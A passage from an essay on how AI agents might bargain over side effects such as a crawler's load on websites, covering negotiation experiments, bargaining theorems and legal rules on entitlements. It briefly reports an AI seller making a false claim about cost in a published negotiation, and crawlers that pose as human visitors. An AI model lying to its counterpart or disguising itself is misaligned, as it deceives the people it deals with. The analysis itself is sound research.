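Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract for up to eight turns before the first move, and tested three forms. In a *coded square contract*, the players agree which squares each will give the other chips for. A separate language model, the judge, turns the agreement into a structured record, which both players must approve. A program then transfers the chips, and a player who has promised a chip but no longer has one scores zero. A *natural-language square contract* covers the same kind of promise but isn't turned into a structured record. Instead, the judge rereads the negotiation before each move to decide whether the contract covers that move. In a *coded points contract*, a player promises the other up to 20 of its points if it reaches the goal.

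The table gives averages over the six models in the version with delayed payments. Joint reward is a fraction of the maximum of 140.

| Contract | Joint reward | Both players finish | Both beat their solo scores (asymmetric boards) | Broken promises outside the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0% | 32% |
| Points, in code | 0.78 | 62% | 10% | 30% |
| Squares, in code | 0.89 | 79% | 6% | 29% |
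| Squares, in natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 9% | 33% |

The coded square contract did best because players no longer had to rely on promises for the squares they needed most. On asymmetric boards it raised Blue's average score by 68%, while Red's didn't change significantly. This improved the joint total, but Red had little reason to sign. Wyse and colleagues suggest that, to benefit, Red would have had to plan a new route and a favourable contract together, and that the models defaulted to balanced terms instead.

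Natural-language contracts were worse than no contract on the mutually dependent boards. Both players finished in 46% of games with a natural-language contract, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with a coded one. Both kinds of square contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, so the terms don't explain the difference. The players needed four chips from each other, so they still had to arrange more help during play. They accepted only 0.7 further arrangements per game with a natural-language contract, compared with 1.4 with a coded one. When they turned down an arrangement, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% with a coded contract. They seem to have treated an incomplete contract as if it covered all the help they needed.

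A website and a crawler could make the same mistake by agreeing to "crawl gently" without setting a number of requests per minute. Both might believe they had dealt with the problem. A contract written in code avoids this ambiguity, but it can only enforce terms that someone thought to include.

Contracts mattered less when players could swap chips on the spot. Joint reward in that case was 0.81 without a contract and 0.84 with a coded square contract. Binding terms are therefore most valuable when one side must act first and trust the other to follow through. A website takes this risk when it pays in advance for a month of slower crawling, but risks much less if it pays after each slow visit.

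These figures come from a narrow test. Each model played only with copies of itself, and played every combination of board and contract once, except for GPT-4.1, which had five runs. All six models were well behind the best available by the end of 2026. They also differed widely from one another, so it is risky to apply the averages to any new model.

### What a stronger position is worth

The Coase theorem leaves the price open within a range, and the experiments show some of what determines it. On asymmetric boards, Red can refuse a deal and still finish, much as a crawler with a right of access can refuse a website's offer and keep crawling. The points contract let Red turn this advantage into a payment, and Red could demand more when it knew how badly Blue needed help. Wyse and colleagues measured the points Red would receive if Blue finished, minus the points Red promised in return.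 For two GPT-4.1 players, this figure averaged 12.9 when they could see each other's chips, position and best route, and 5.1 when they couldn't.

A website may therefore weaken its bargaining position by telling a crawler exactly how much each visit costs the site. A crawler that knows its extra speed costs the website 40 can demand almost 40 to slow down. But if the website doesn't disclose its costs, the crawler may not believe that a deal is possible.

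The form of payment also affected how equal the terms were. On asymmetric boards, points contracts left only one player due any points in 39% of cases, while coded square contracts had both sides cover an equal number of squares in 49% of cases. The player who opened the negotiation also had an advantage. Red always went first and secured about 60% of the points even on boards where both players were equally placed.

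Red did best on asymmetric boards when it presented an offer as final, with an average net gain of 7.4 points. Haiku appealed to fairness in 74% of its contracts, compared with 39% for the other models, and the Llama models rarely argued that the other side needed them more. The researchers classified these tactics after the games instead of assigning them, so the figures can't separate the effect of an ultimatum from that of the situations in which agents chose to issue one.

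### Bargaining over hidden values

A crawler doesn't know what its visits cost a website, just as a seller doesn't usually know how much a buyer would pay. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on negotiating a price with a simulated opponent. The opponent was a program with a secret limit, a degree of urgency and a bargaining style. It followed the same rules against every model, so differences in the results came from the models.

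Twelve of the 13 models reached a deal in more than 93% of the cases where one was possible, and they almost never agreed to a price when no price could suit both sides. They were less good at getting favourable terms. Their share of the surplus, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take, ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. The other model, GPT-4o-mini, got 19%, half as much as a simple rule that gave up 30% of its remaining room at every offer.

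Extra information often did not help the models. Every model earned less when the opponent's messages contained honest clues about its style, apparently because a friendly tone encouraged the models to concede too much. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 an exact calculation of what the opponent's offers implied about its secrets closed only 1% of the gap to the best possible strategy. The test included newer models than the board game did, such as GPT-5.5, but their makers have since released stronger ones.

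In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models bargain as a supplier and a shop in 9,840 negotiations. The supplier can make a product for 30 per unit, and the shop usually sells it for 60. Only the shop knows whether it expects to sell about 80 units or about 40. For up to ten rounds, the two take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. In most of the tests, each round of delay reduces the value of the deal.

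In the main test of nine models, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time, and their deals contained 95.4% of the largest possible surplus. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, when perfectly rational players would have needed 1.25. After losses from delay, the agents kept only 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% for the rational players. In practice, how much a slow negotiation matters depends on what happens during it. A few seconds of talk between two programs does almost no harm, but a crawler that runs at full speed while its principal waits for a manager's approval keeps doing damage.

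In 19.2% of negotiations, the three weakest models accepted a deal that left them worse off, despite instructions to refuse. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the three strongest models. A website that used a weak model could, for example, pay 45 to avoid a loss of 40. A program that compares the payment with the loss before the website signs would prevent this, provided that the website knows its loss.

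Better models didn't always get the larger share. When models played copies of themselves, the buyer took 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The strongest Alibaba model kept only 27% when it sold to the best models of the other two companies. Instructions mattered even more. How patient the prompts told each side to be accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design produced. Liang and Xu point out that a principal can choose this setting freely, so an agent can bargain patiently even when its principal is in a hurry.

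Almost all of this evidence comes from experiments with invented money. Liang and Xu also describe Project Deal, a demonstration by Anthropic in which Claude agents traded employees' real belongings without people taking part in the bargaining. The more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. The same could happen in deals over side effects, because a large firm can usually afford a better agent than a volunteer whose website it crawls.

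### More than two agents

Imas and Krishnan tested whether AI agents could do without money. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Small groups managed to barter, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. With 12 agents there are 66 possible pairs, and a useful trade may have to pass through several of them.

A central planner helped slightly but didn't solve the problem. Letting the agents issue IOUs didn't solve it either, because they never used the IOUs as money, even though they said in conversation that doing so would be sensible. Adding an exchange with prices and a common currency let every agent achieve its goal. With eight agents, the exchange needed 23 messages in each direction.

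Bargaining over harm is easier than barter in that a website can pay a crawler in money and doesn't have to own something the crawler wants. It is harder in that the damage to a website depends on all its crawlers at once, whereas an exchange works because each trade concerns only its buyer and seller. The experiment therefore shows how much agents depend on shared institutions but gives little evidence about whether ten crawlers could agree on a joint limit. Its results are also hard to apply to current models, because the published account doesn't identify the models it used.

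Albayaydh and Zhao, who tested truthful bidding under the VCG rule, found a similar divide. When two agents bargained by a fixed sequence of offers and replies, both models tested reached agreement every time, compared with about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation. When three agents had to divide goods fairly, they succeeded in only 4.2% of trials.

### Experiments with a victim

Few of these games contain a side effect that harms only one party. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player both causes harm and suffers it, so the same fine benefits both. In the board game, Red withholds help from Blue by refusing to trade but does no damage. A buyer and seller who can't agree on a price are no worse off than before. Even in the simulation that Scheid and colleagues ran to test their online Coase theorem, the spillover was a benefit, so the downstream firm paid for more of the activity.

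The missing case is harder because the party that causes a one-sided harm has no reason to accept a fine. Suppose the website proposes that the crawler pay 35 whenever it runs at full speed. The crawler would then choose half speed and earn 70, but it can earn 100 by refusing to sign. Sharing rewards fails for the same reason. Half speed would become the crawler's best choice only if the two sides exchanged more than three-sevenths of their gains and losses, which would leave the crawler with less than 36.

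The website has to give the agent a reason to sign. The contracts in *Get It in Writing* can include a payment on signing, so the website could offer 35 at the start and leave the fine of 35 in place. The agent would then end with 105 at half speed and 100 at full speed, so it would sign and slow down. The website would end at −45 instead of −50.

The ambulance game is the clearest test of such a bargain. Several cars approach a point where the road narrows, with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 points for every time step until it gets through, and each car loses only 1. The cars' top speed is a quarter of the ambulance's. If seven cars each lost one step to save the ambulance one step, they would lose 7 points in total and save it 100. But the cars gain nothing from letting it pass, so they will agree only if the ambulance gives them points in return.

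The ambulance proposes a price between 0 and 100 per unit of distance. When it passes the merge, it pays each car behind it that price for every unit of distance between them. A car still ahead pays the ambulance at the same rate. Agents trained with these contracts did much better in total than agents trained separately, and about as well as the single controller.

Helou's simulated polluter also harmed others, but it received a subsidy fixed in advance, while the ambulance and the cars had to agree on a price. Conditions favoured agreement, because the researchers supplied the right form of contract, measured every position exactly and enforced every payment. The ambulance paid only because the cars were allowed to stay in its way, and a law requiring them to yield could clear the road at no cost to the ambulance.

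## Transaction costs and the failure of bargaining

In the ambulance game, the researchers did most of the work of arranging a deal, but outside a simulation somebody else has to do it. Economists call the costs of this work transaction costs. They include finding the other parties (search), settling terms with them (agreement) and making sure everyone keeps to the terms (enforcement). A deal between the crawler and the ordinary website is worthwhile only if these costs total less than the joint gain of 10.

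### What AI agents make cheaper

Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, makes the most ambitious case for bargaining in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. He argues that societies fell back on blanket rules because bargaining cost too much, and that AI agents could remove most of that cost. In his main example, a delivery truck's agent plans a route past the home of a child with asthma. The family's agent broadcasts a price for entering the street, and the truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, everyone's agents drop the price, whereas a ban on diesel fumes would treat the delivery and the hospital trip alike.

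In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more guarded. They point out that agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. An agent can also negotiate with many parties at once and start early, for instance in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027. But they leave open whether people would be better off overall.

Finding the other party becomes easier mainly when that party is willing to be found. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl feature lets website owners charge agents for crawling. Shahidi and colleagues see a Pigouvian logic in this, since crawlers pay for the costs they impose. However, a Pigouvian charge equals the harm, and here the owner chooses the price. An owner who can refuse all crawling could ask almost 70 for a half-speed crawl that costs the site 10, so the feature is closer to a final offer in a negotiation.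 The feature also can't charge crawlers that pass for human visitors, as more capable agents can.

Easier search also creates new problems. When AI made it easy to write a tailored job application, employers received so many that choosing between them became harder. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion, and expect some platforms to respond by charging for posts, which would deliberately bring back a transaction cost. A website that invited claims and offers from any agent could have the same problem. Firms may also make their prices harder to compare, a practice known as price obfuscation. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to end them.

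Some of the remaining costs may be deliberate. *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, Rothschild's published comment on the paper, observes that agents talking in ordinary language could bring the cost of communication close to zero. But large platforms can keep it high by restricting which agents may communicate within their services, and they have a reason to, since customers who can't easily leave are worth more to them. Rothschild also argues that researchers should compare agents with the people they would replace, not with a perfect negotiator. By that standard, agents have a clear advantage in small disputes, since hardly anyone would spend an afternoon negotiating over a gain of 10.

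In experiments, two agents usually reach agreement, and Krier expects work that now costs $10,000 in legal fees to cost pennies. But automated negotiators can still fail in ways that people would notice and correct. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a creator's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that leaves after two, so they never make a deal even if both would accept the discounted price. Similarly, if a dozen agents request the same content at once, the creator's agent may interpret this as high demand and raise the price until they all leave.

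To enforce agreements, Krier suggests reputation systems, the courts if a company refuses to pay, and automatic escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the other side has performed. Escrow suits the crawler because a program can count its requests per minute. Identity is a harder problem, and Shahidi and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. A firm paid to slow its crawler could send the remaining requests through a second crawler under another name. To prevent this, somebody has to build and run a system that ties agents to their owners.

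### What neither side will reveal

Easy communication doesn't give the parties reliable information, because it makes lying easy too. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) publishes a conversation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that includes a false claim about cost.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved how much this matters. A seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only how likely each possible value is for the other. The two values are independent, every value in each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can meet all four of these requirements:

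- The object changes hands whenever it is worth more to the buyer, and only then.
- Each side does best by reporting its value honestly if the other does.
- Neither side, knowing its own value, expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

The requirement of honesty doesn't exclude any form of bargaining. For any procedure, a coordinator could ask both sides for their values and then carry out what they would have done in equilibrium, so neither side would have a reason to lie to the coordinator. The theorem therefore applies to programs as well as people, however many messages they exchange.

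A buyer is tempted to understate the object's value to pay less, and a seller is tempted to overstate it. A procedure that removes these temptations has to give each side a share of the gain, and the two shares add up to more than the whole gain. For example, the VCG mechanism gave the crawler and the website 60 each from a joint gain of 60, so an outsider had to supply the other 60.

In the standard example, the cost to the agent of slowing down and the value of the slowdown to the website are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the two made every worthwhile deal, the average gain would be 16.7, counting cases where no deal is worthwhile as zero. Achieving this would take an outside subsidy of at least 16.7, as much as the gain itself. Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure completes a deal only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. Schottmüller (2023) calculates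 in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* that the average gain is then 14.1, which is 27/32 of the maximum, or about 84%.

The share of deals lost is larger than the share of value lost. The slowdown is worth more than it costs in half of all cases, but it is worth at least 25 more in only 9/32 of all cases, so 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. The crawler and the ordinary website fail to make a deal because the slowdown costs 30 and is worth 40, a gain of only 10.

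In one procedure that achieves the 27/32, both sides name a price at the same moment, and they trade at the average if the website offers more than the agent asks. In equilibrium, an agent with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 25, and a website with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 8.3. The agent therefore asks for 45 and the website offers 35. Because each has shifted its price to get better terms, they don't trade, and the crawler continues at full speed.

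The loss can be worse with other probabilities. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no procedure can guarantee a larger fraction. Whoever designs that procedure must know how likely each value is. A simpler method randomly picks one side to make a single final offer, but researchers have proved only that it secures at least about 37% of the possible gains.

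The theorem also indicates that narrowing the range of possible values would help. If everyone knows that slowing down never costs an agent more than 35 and is always worth at least 35 to a website, both will always accept a fixed price of 35. Agents could narrow the range by checking evidence such as server logs, although a website that discloses its losses weakens its bargaining position.

Bargaining can also work better when each side knows less about its own value or cost. In one of Schottmüller's examples, rescaled to the crawler, the website learns only whether the slowdown is worth more than 33, and the agent learns only whether it costs less than 67. They trade at 50 if both conditions hold. This secures 89% of the possible gains because each side has less to misreport. More detailed categories raise the figure to 97.5%. A principal could give its agent only this rough information.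 But a website that secretly learned the slowdown was worth only 40 would refuse to pay 50, so each side has a reason to learn more than it is supposed to.

Marx (2024) finds that when two parties' possible values overlap, bargaining can be fully efficient only if they have equal bargaining power, although they needn't own equal shares of what they are bargaining over. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, show that when each side's gain or loss is private and uniformly distributed, even the most efficient procedure is biased towards the status quo. There will therefore be too much crawling if it is allowed by default, and too little if websites can refuse it by default.

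### Free riders and holdouts

More parties bring two further problems. A free rider benefits from a deal without helping to pay for it. A holdout is a party whose consent is needed and who withholds it to get a larger share.

In 2000, Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson asked whether the Coase theorem still holds if people can choose whether to join the negotiation. In their model, those who join bargain perfectly and at no cost, and those who stay out can still benefit from the result. In the crawler example, suppose ten small websites share a server, and a slower crawl would save each of them 4, for a total of 40. The agent has the right to crawl and would slow down for 30.

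At least eight sites have to join, because seven would save only 28 between them, less than the total cost of 30. The eighth site to join pays 3.75 and saves 4, a gain of 0.25. Once eight others have joined, a site saves 4 whether or not it joins, and joining would cost it 3.33. If every site joins with the same probability, joining and staying out are equally attractive when that probability is about 23%, and the chance that eight or more join is then about 1 in 5,000. The sites could also settle on exactly eight joining, but nothing determines which two stay out.

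Better communication doesn't change these payoffs. The sites could draw up a contract that takes effect only if all ten sign, with each paying 3. But if nine have signed, they can save 36 by paying the 30 themselves. The tenth site may therefore doubt that they would let the deal collapse, and wait for them to go ahead without it.

Holdouts appear when each site has the right to refuse. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, study a proposal that needs everyone's agreement, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. They prove that as the group grows, the probability that everyone agrees to an efficient proposal falls to zero. This can happen even if everyone knows the proposal is efficient. That knowledge can be enough for two parties to reach a deal, but people in a large group can still misstate their own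 gains or losses.

Segal, in *Contracting with Externalities*, finds a similar difficulty when one party contracts with many others whose choices affect each other. An efficient outcome is possible if each contract depends on what all the others report, because the central party can then punish anyone who refuses. But in a large group with enough random noise, no single report affects the outcome much, and the inefficiency returns.

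### Bargaining clubs and self-assessed prices

Krier anticipates the holdout problem. In his example, a developer wants to put up a building that the neighbours dislike, and one homeowner demands an absurd price. He proposes a bargaining club, in which each homeowner privately enters the least they would accept and software combines the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, everyone is paid at a common price. Krier argues that homeowners do best to enter their true minimum, since overstating it could prevent the deal and wouldn't raise their payment.

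This is true for most members but not for the one whose minimum sets the price. Suppose three websites share a server, can refuse the crawler, and would lose 2, 3 and 5 from a half-speed crawl. The lowest price all three would accept is 5 each, so the agent pays 15. If the site that would lose 5 claims it would lose 20, the agent pays 60 for a crawl worth 70, and that site receives 20 instead of 5.

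Fixing the price before anyone reports would remove this temptation, but then the most reluctant member could block the deal for everyone. Suppose the developer can afford 70 per homeowner, and each homeowner's minimum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The average minimum is 50, so in a large neighbourhood the project is almost certainly worth more than it costs. But the chance that everybody accepts 70 is 49% with two homeowners, under 3% with ten and almost zero with a hundred.

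Mailath and Postlewaite show that no scheme can avoid this in a large group if joining is voluntary and no outsider adds money. Krier also imagines 10,000 residents whose agents instantly agree on a single price for a factory's pollution. Software can quickly add up 10,000 residents' figures, but the residents still have the same reasons to inflate them.

Krier's other reply is a self-assessed tax, often called a Harberger tax after the economist Arnold Harberger. An owner who names a price regularly pays a percentage of it as tax, so naming an absurd price becomes expensive. If a website would lose *m* from a crawl and claims a price *p*, its expected result is

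*q*(*p*) · (*p* − *m*) − *tp*

where *q*(*p*) is the probability that the crawler accepts and *t* is the tax rate. Suppose that the crawler's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The table shows the price that gives each of two websites its best result.

| Tax rate | Price claimed by a site that loses 10 | Price claimed by a site that loses 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 75 |
| 50% | 30 | 50 |
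| 90% | 10 | 30 |

The tax reduces inflated claims, but no single rate leads both sites to claim their true losses. At 50%, the site that loses 10 still claims three times its loss. At 90%, the site that loses 50 has to let crawlers in for 30. To get accurate claims from every site, an authority would already need to know each site's loss.

The tax also makes it costly to hold the right to refuse. At a rate of 50%, a site that honestly claims 50 owes 25 in tax and gains nothing when a crawler accepts. It would leave the scheme if it could, so the tax avoids Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem by dropping the requirement that nobody expects to lose by taking part. The authority could return the revenue to the websites, as long as no site's refund depended on its own claim.

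Krier adds that people who repeatedly name extreme prices could lose voting weight, and that a group that blocks a project should reimburse everyone who would have benefited. Reducing voting weight would let projects go ahead over the objections of people who previously had a veto. Reimbursement resembles the VCG payment of 30 that the website owed for slowing the crawler, and it requires someone to establish what the others actually lost. These measures could work, but they replace the consent of the affected parties with a rule that an institution imposes. Krier accepts part of this, since he wants courts to enforce the contracts and democratic politics to decide who starts with which right.

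### When rivals cannot bind one another

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that bargaining can fail even if negotiation is free. In their model, *N* competing firms decide what share of their tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm *s*, but the displaced worker then spends less, which costs all the firms together *ℓ* in sales. The firm that automates bears only *ℓ*/*N* of this loss. Each further task is harder to automate, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. The share that is best for a single firm, and the share that is best for all the firms together, are

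single firm: (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

all firms together: (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

Suppose a worker costs 1 per task and AI costs 0.3, so *s* is 0.7. If displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income and spend half their income in the sector, *ℓ* is 0.35. With seven firms and *k* equal to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn more at 35%. Workers also lose from the excess automation, so it doesn't simply move income from them to owners.

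Bargaining between a firm and its own workers can't fix this, even if every worker has a capable AI agent. Severance pay makes automation less attractive and supports the workers' spending, but rival firms outside the negotiation lose most of the sales. A group of *M* firms that act together will choose an automation rate of (*s* − *Mℓ*/*N*)/*k*, which is 50% for four firms. Only an agreement among all seven firms lowers the rate to 35%.

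Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why the firms won't reach such an agreement. Each firm gains by breaking it, whatever the others do. The damage that any one firm causes is spread too thinly for others to negotiate over it. Rivals can't observe how much a firm has automated, so they can't write a contract about it. And because automation is hard to reverse, later punishment can't undo a breach. They conclude that the fundamental obstacle is incentives, not transaction costs.

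That conclusion depends on not counting enforcement as a transaction cost. The temptation to break an agreement defeats bargaining only if the agreement isn't binding. Suppose a court could see each firm's automation rate and enforce a contract under which a firm pays its rivals 0.30 for every task it automates. Each firm would choose 0.7 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 35%. This payment equals the tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend and works like the fine that made learning agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. They therefore show that bargaining fails without enforcement, and give good reasons to expect enforcement to be difficult, but they don't show that bargaining would fail if enforcement were free too.

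Even with binding contracts, the firms would still have to be persuaded to sign. The table shows each of the seven firms' extra profit in the model, compared with no automation, as a percentage of its original wage bill.

| Who signs | A firm that signs | A firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 1.6 |
| Six firms | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| All seven | 6.1 | – |

If the other six are going to sign anyway, the seventh earns 9.1 by staying out and 6.1 by joining. The firms could agree that the contract takes effect only if all of them sign, so that a refusal would leave everyone with 1.6. But if one firm refused, the other six could still earn 4.8 by going ahead, so their threat to abandon the deal is weak unless they can commit to it in advance. This is the same free-rider problem as with the ten websites, and free negotiation doesn't solve it.

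*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains that in a prisoner's dilemma, no unconditional promise by one side leads both to cooperate. Researchers have therefore proposed promises that depend on what the others promise. These can require the agents to reveal their strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical. A program could disclose its code more easily than a board could disclose its intentions, but a rival's negotiating code wouldn't show how many workers the rival had replaced. A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records, which is why Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect a tax to work where private contracts fail.

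### How people bargain over harm

People bargain much more successfully in the laboratory than the theory of private information might suggest, provided the experimenter removes the obstacles to bargaining. In 1982, Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer published experiments in which a coin toss gave one of two people the right to choose an outcome alone. This person could secure $12 without the other's agreement, but the two could share $14 if they chose a different outcome. The great majority of pairs chose the outcome worth $14. When both knew all the payoffs, most split the money evenly, so the person with the right accepted $7 instead of at least $12. In later experiments, people who had won the right in a game and were told they had earned it kept more of the money. Groups of up to 20 people also usually found the best joint outcome.

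These results support the claim that bargaining is efficient, but contradict the assumption that people always use their full legal advantage. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the payoffs were in cash, the experimenters enforced the agreements, and nobody had been harmed before the bargaining began.

Bargaining becomes harder when people feel they own what is being traded. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler reported an experiment with 44 students, half of whom received a mug that the university shop sold for $6. The mugs were assigned at random, so about 11 of the 22 should have changed hands. In four rounds of trading, the students traded 4, 1, 2 and 2 mugs. The typical owner wanted $5.25, while the typical buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. When the students traded tokens with a fixed cash value under the same rules, the number of trades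 was close to the prediction, so transaction costs can't explain why so few mugs were traded.

Economists call this gap between asking and offering prices the endowment effect, and they dispute its causes. In 2005, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no significant gap for mugs after training participants and taking other steps to prevent misunderstandings. If the gap is real for website owners, an agent that faithfully represents its principal will reproduce it. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct such biases or respect them.

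Anger can also keep people from bargaining. In 1999, Ward Farnsworth published interviews with lawyers from 20 nuisance cases, disputes over harms such as noise and smells, in which a court had granted or refused an order to stop the activity. Like Coase's confectioner, the losing side could then have offered to buy the right. The parties didn't bargain after the judgment in any of the 20 cases, and the lawyers didn't think they would have if the other side had won. The lawyers mentioned hostility between the parties and a dislike of trading such rights for cash. There may have been no worthwhile deal in some of these cases, but the lawyers' explanations suggest that the parties didn't look for one. A principal who refuses to deal with a neighbour can instruct an AI agent to refuse as well, even though the agent has no grudge of its own.

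Neighbours can also settle conflicts without bargaining over legal rights. Robert Ellickson studied cattle trespass in Shasta County, California, where the conflicts closely resembled Coase's example of the rancher and the farmer. The law made ranchers liable for damage by straying cattle in some parts of the county and generally didn't in others, but Ellickson found that this made little difference. Residents expected owners to control their animals, but they put up with minor damage and repaid one another with favours instead of money. They gossiped about persistent offenders and eventually threatened to harm their cattle.

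Such norms depend on people who expect to meet again and can recognize one another. A comparable custom on the web is that crawlers stay away from the pages a site's owner lists in a robots.txt file, but an anonymous crawler can ignore the file without losing anyone's goodwill.

The closest parallel to a website paying a crawler to slow down comes from Denmark, where waterworks offered farmers money to change how they cultivated land above vulnerable groundwater. Jens Abildtrup, Frank Jensen and Alex Dubgaard surveyed these negotiations in 2012. The two sides could identify each other and the law recognized their contracts, but imperfect information, transaction costs and behaviour that didn't maximize anyone's gains kept the negotiations from working as the Coase theorem predicts. The three economists concluded that a standard scheme for all farmers, or even compulsory purchase, could sometimes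 protect the water more cheaply than individual deals.

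## Who holds the right, and how it is protected

Compulsory purchase, which the three economists considered for the Danish groundwater, lets the state take land without the owner's consent at a price the state sets. The farmer owns the land but can't refuse to sell it. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) built a general framework for legal disputes on this distinction between having a right and being able to refuse to give it up.

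In their framework, a legal system must first decide who has the entitlement, meaning the legal right to do something or to be free of its effects when someone else does it. For example, either one neighbour has a right to make noise or the other has a right to silence. If the law doesn't decide, the stronger or shrewder side wins. Courts also make this decision when they seem to do nothing. A court that leaves an injured person to bear the cost of a car accident gives the driver a right to be free of liability. Likewise, a court that gives websites no claim against crawlers gives the crawlers' owners a right to crawl. If the law enforces neither side's right, the result depends on whether the website can block the crawler despite its disguise.

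The legal system must then decide how to protect the entitlement:

- Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts.
- Under a liability rule, anyone can take or destroy it without consent by paying an amount that a court or other public body sets.
- Under an inalienability rule, the holder can't sell it, even to a willing buyer.

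All three kinds of protection can apply to the same house. A neighbour who wants it has to meet the owner's price, the government can take it if it pays compensation, and the owner can't validly sell it while drunk.

Calabresi and Melamed decide who should hold a right based on efficiency, the distribution of wealth and other ideas of justice. On efficiency grounds, the cost of harm should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, it should fall on the party that could most easily pay the other to correct a mistake. Distribution matters because every choice makes someone richer. A right to make noise benefits people who like noise, even if everyone starts with the same amount of money.

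Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the idea of the cheapest avoider to language-model agents. This principle favours making the provider liable for an agent's failures, since users may be unable to detect or correct a defect. But providers can't foresee every use of their agents and may not want to accept unlimited risk. Gabison and Xian expect providers and users to divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified each side's rights. Their argument is about which of the two should pay, and it doesn't settle whether a harmed outsider should be able to refuse the agent's action or only claim damages.

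### Four rules for pollution, and for agents

Lawyers traditionally saw three ways to settle a dispute between a polluter and a neighbour. Calabresi and Melamed found a fourth by pairing each possible holder of the right with each type of rule that could protect it, a property rule or a liability rule. All four have equivalents for an AI agent.

| Rule | Who holds the right | Protection | What the agent may do |
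|---|---|---|---|
| One | Affected party | Property rule | Act only with permission |
| Two | Affected party | Liability rule | Act, and pay damages set by a court |
| Three | Agent's principal | Property rule | Act unless the affected party pays it to stop |
| Four | Agent's principal | Liability rule | Act until the affected party pays compensation set by a court |

Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl feature works like rule one, because the website's owner names the price.

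In 1972, the Arizona Supreme Court independently reached something like rule four in *Spur Industries v. Del E. Webb Development Co.* Spur ran cattle feedlots in farming country. Del Webb, a developer, bought cheap land nearby, built a retirement town called Sun City and began selling homes in 1960. By 1967, the homes were within 500 feet of the feedlots, and Del Webb sued over the flies and the smell. The court ordered Spur to leave for the sake of the residents, but it also ordered Del Webb to pay a reasonable amount towards the cost of moving or shutting down, because the developer had brought the residents to the nuisance.

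Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, question whether the case is a true example of rule four. (James Krier, a law professor at the University of Michigan, is not the Krier who wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.) Under rule four, Del Webb could have chosen between paying Spur to leave and putting up with the feedlots, and its choice would have provided some evidence of whether removing them was worth the cost. The court did not give it that choice. Krier and Schwab add that Del Webb would have chosen badly on the residents' behalf, since it cared mainly about the homes it had not yet sold.

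Rule four is useful when the polluter deserves protection but the pollution may still be wasteful. Calabresi and Melamed describe a factory that burns cheap coal next to a wealthy district, employs low-income workers and makes a product bought mainly by the poor. Under rules one and two, the workers could lose their jobs. Under rule three, the homeowners might be unable to organize a payment for cleaner coal. Rule four lets the homeowners force the factory to use better coal, but they have to compensate it for the loss. A court could similarly let a large company slow down a charity's crawler if the company compensated the charity.

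If there are many victims, however, rule four requires them to agree on whether to pay, so the free-rider problem returns. Krier and Schwab propose leaving the choice to the polluter instead. The court estimates how much harm the victims would avoid if the polluter stopped, and orders them to pay that amount if it does. In the crawler example, the agent would receive 40 for slowing to half speed or 50 for staying away. It would end with 100 at full speed, 110 at half speed and 50 with no crawl, so it would slow down. The website would end at −50 in every case, and the agent would keep the whole gain from slowing down.

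Krier and Schwab doubt such cases would often reach court, because victims won't sue for an order that makes them pay. But governments use similar arrangements, such as payments to farmers who choose to take land out of cotton production.

### The crawler when deals and damages cost money

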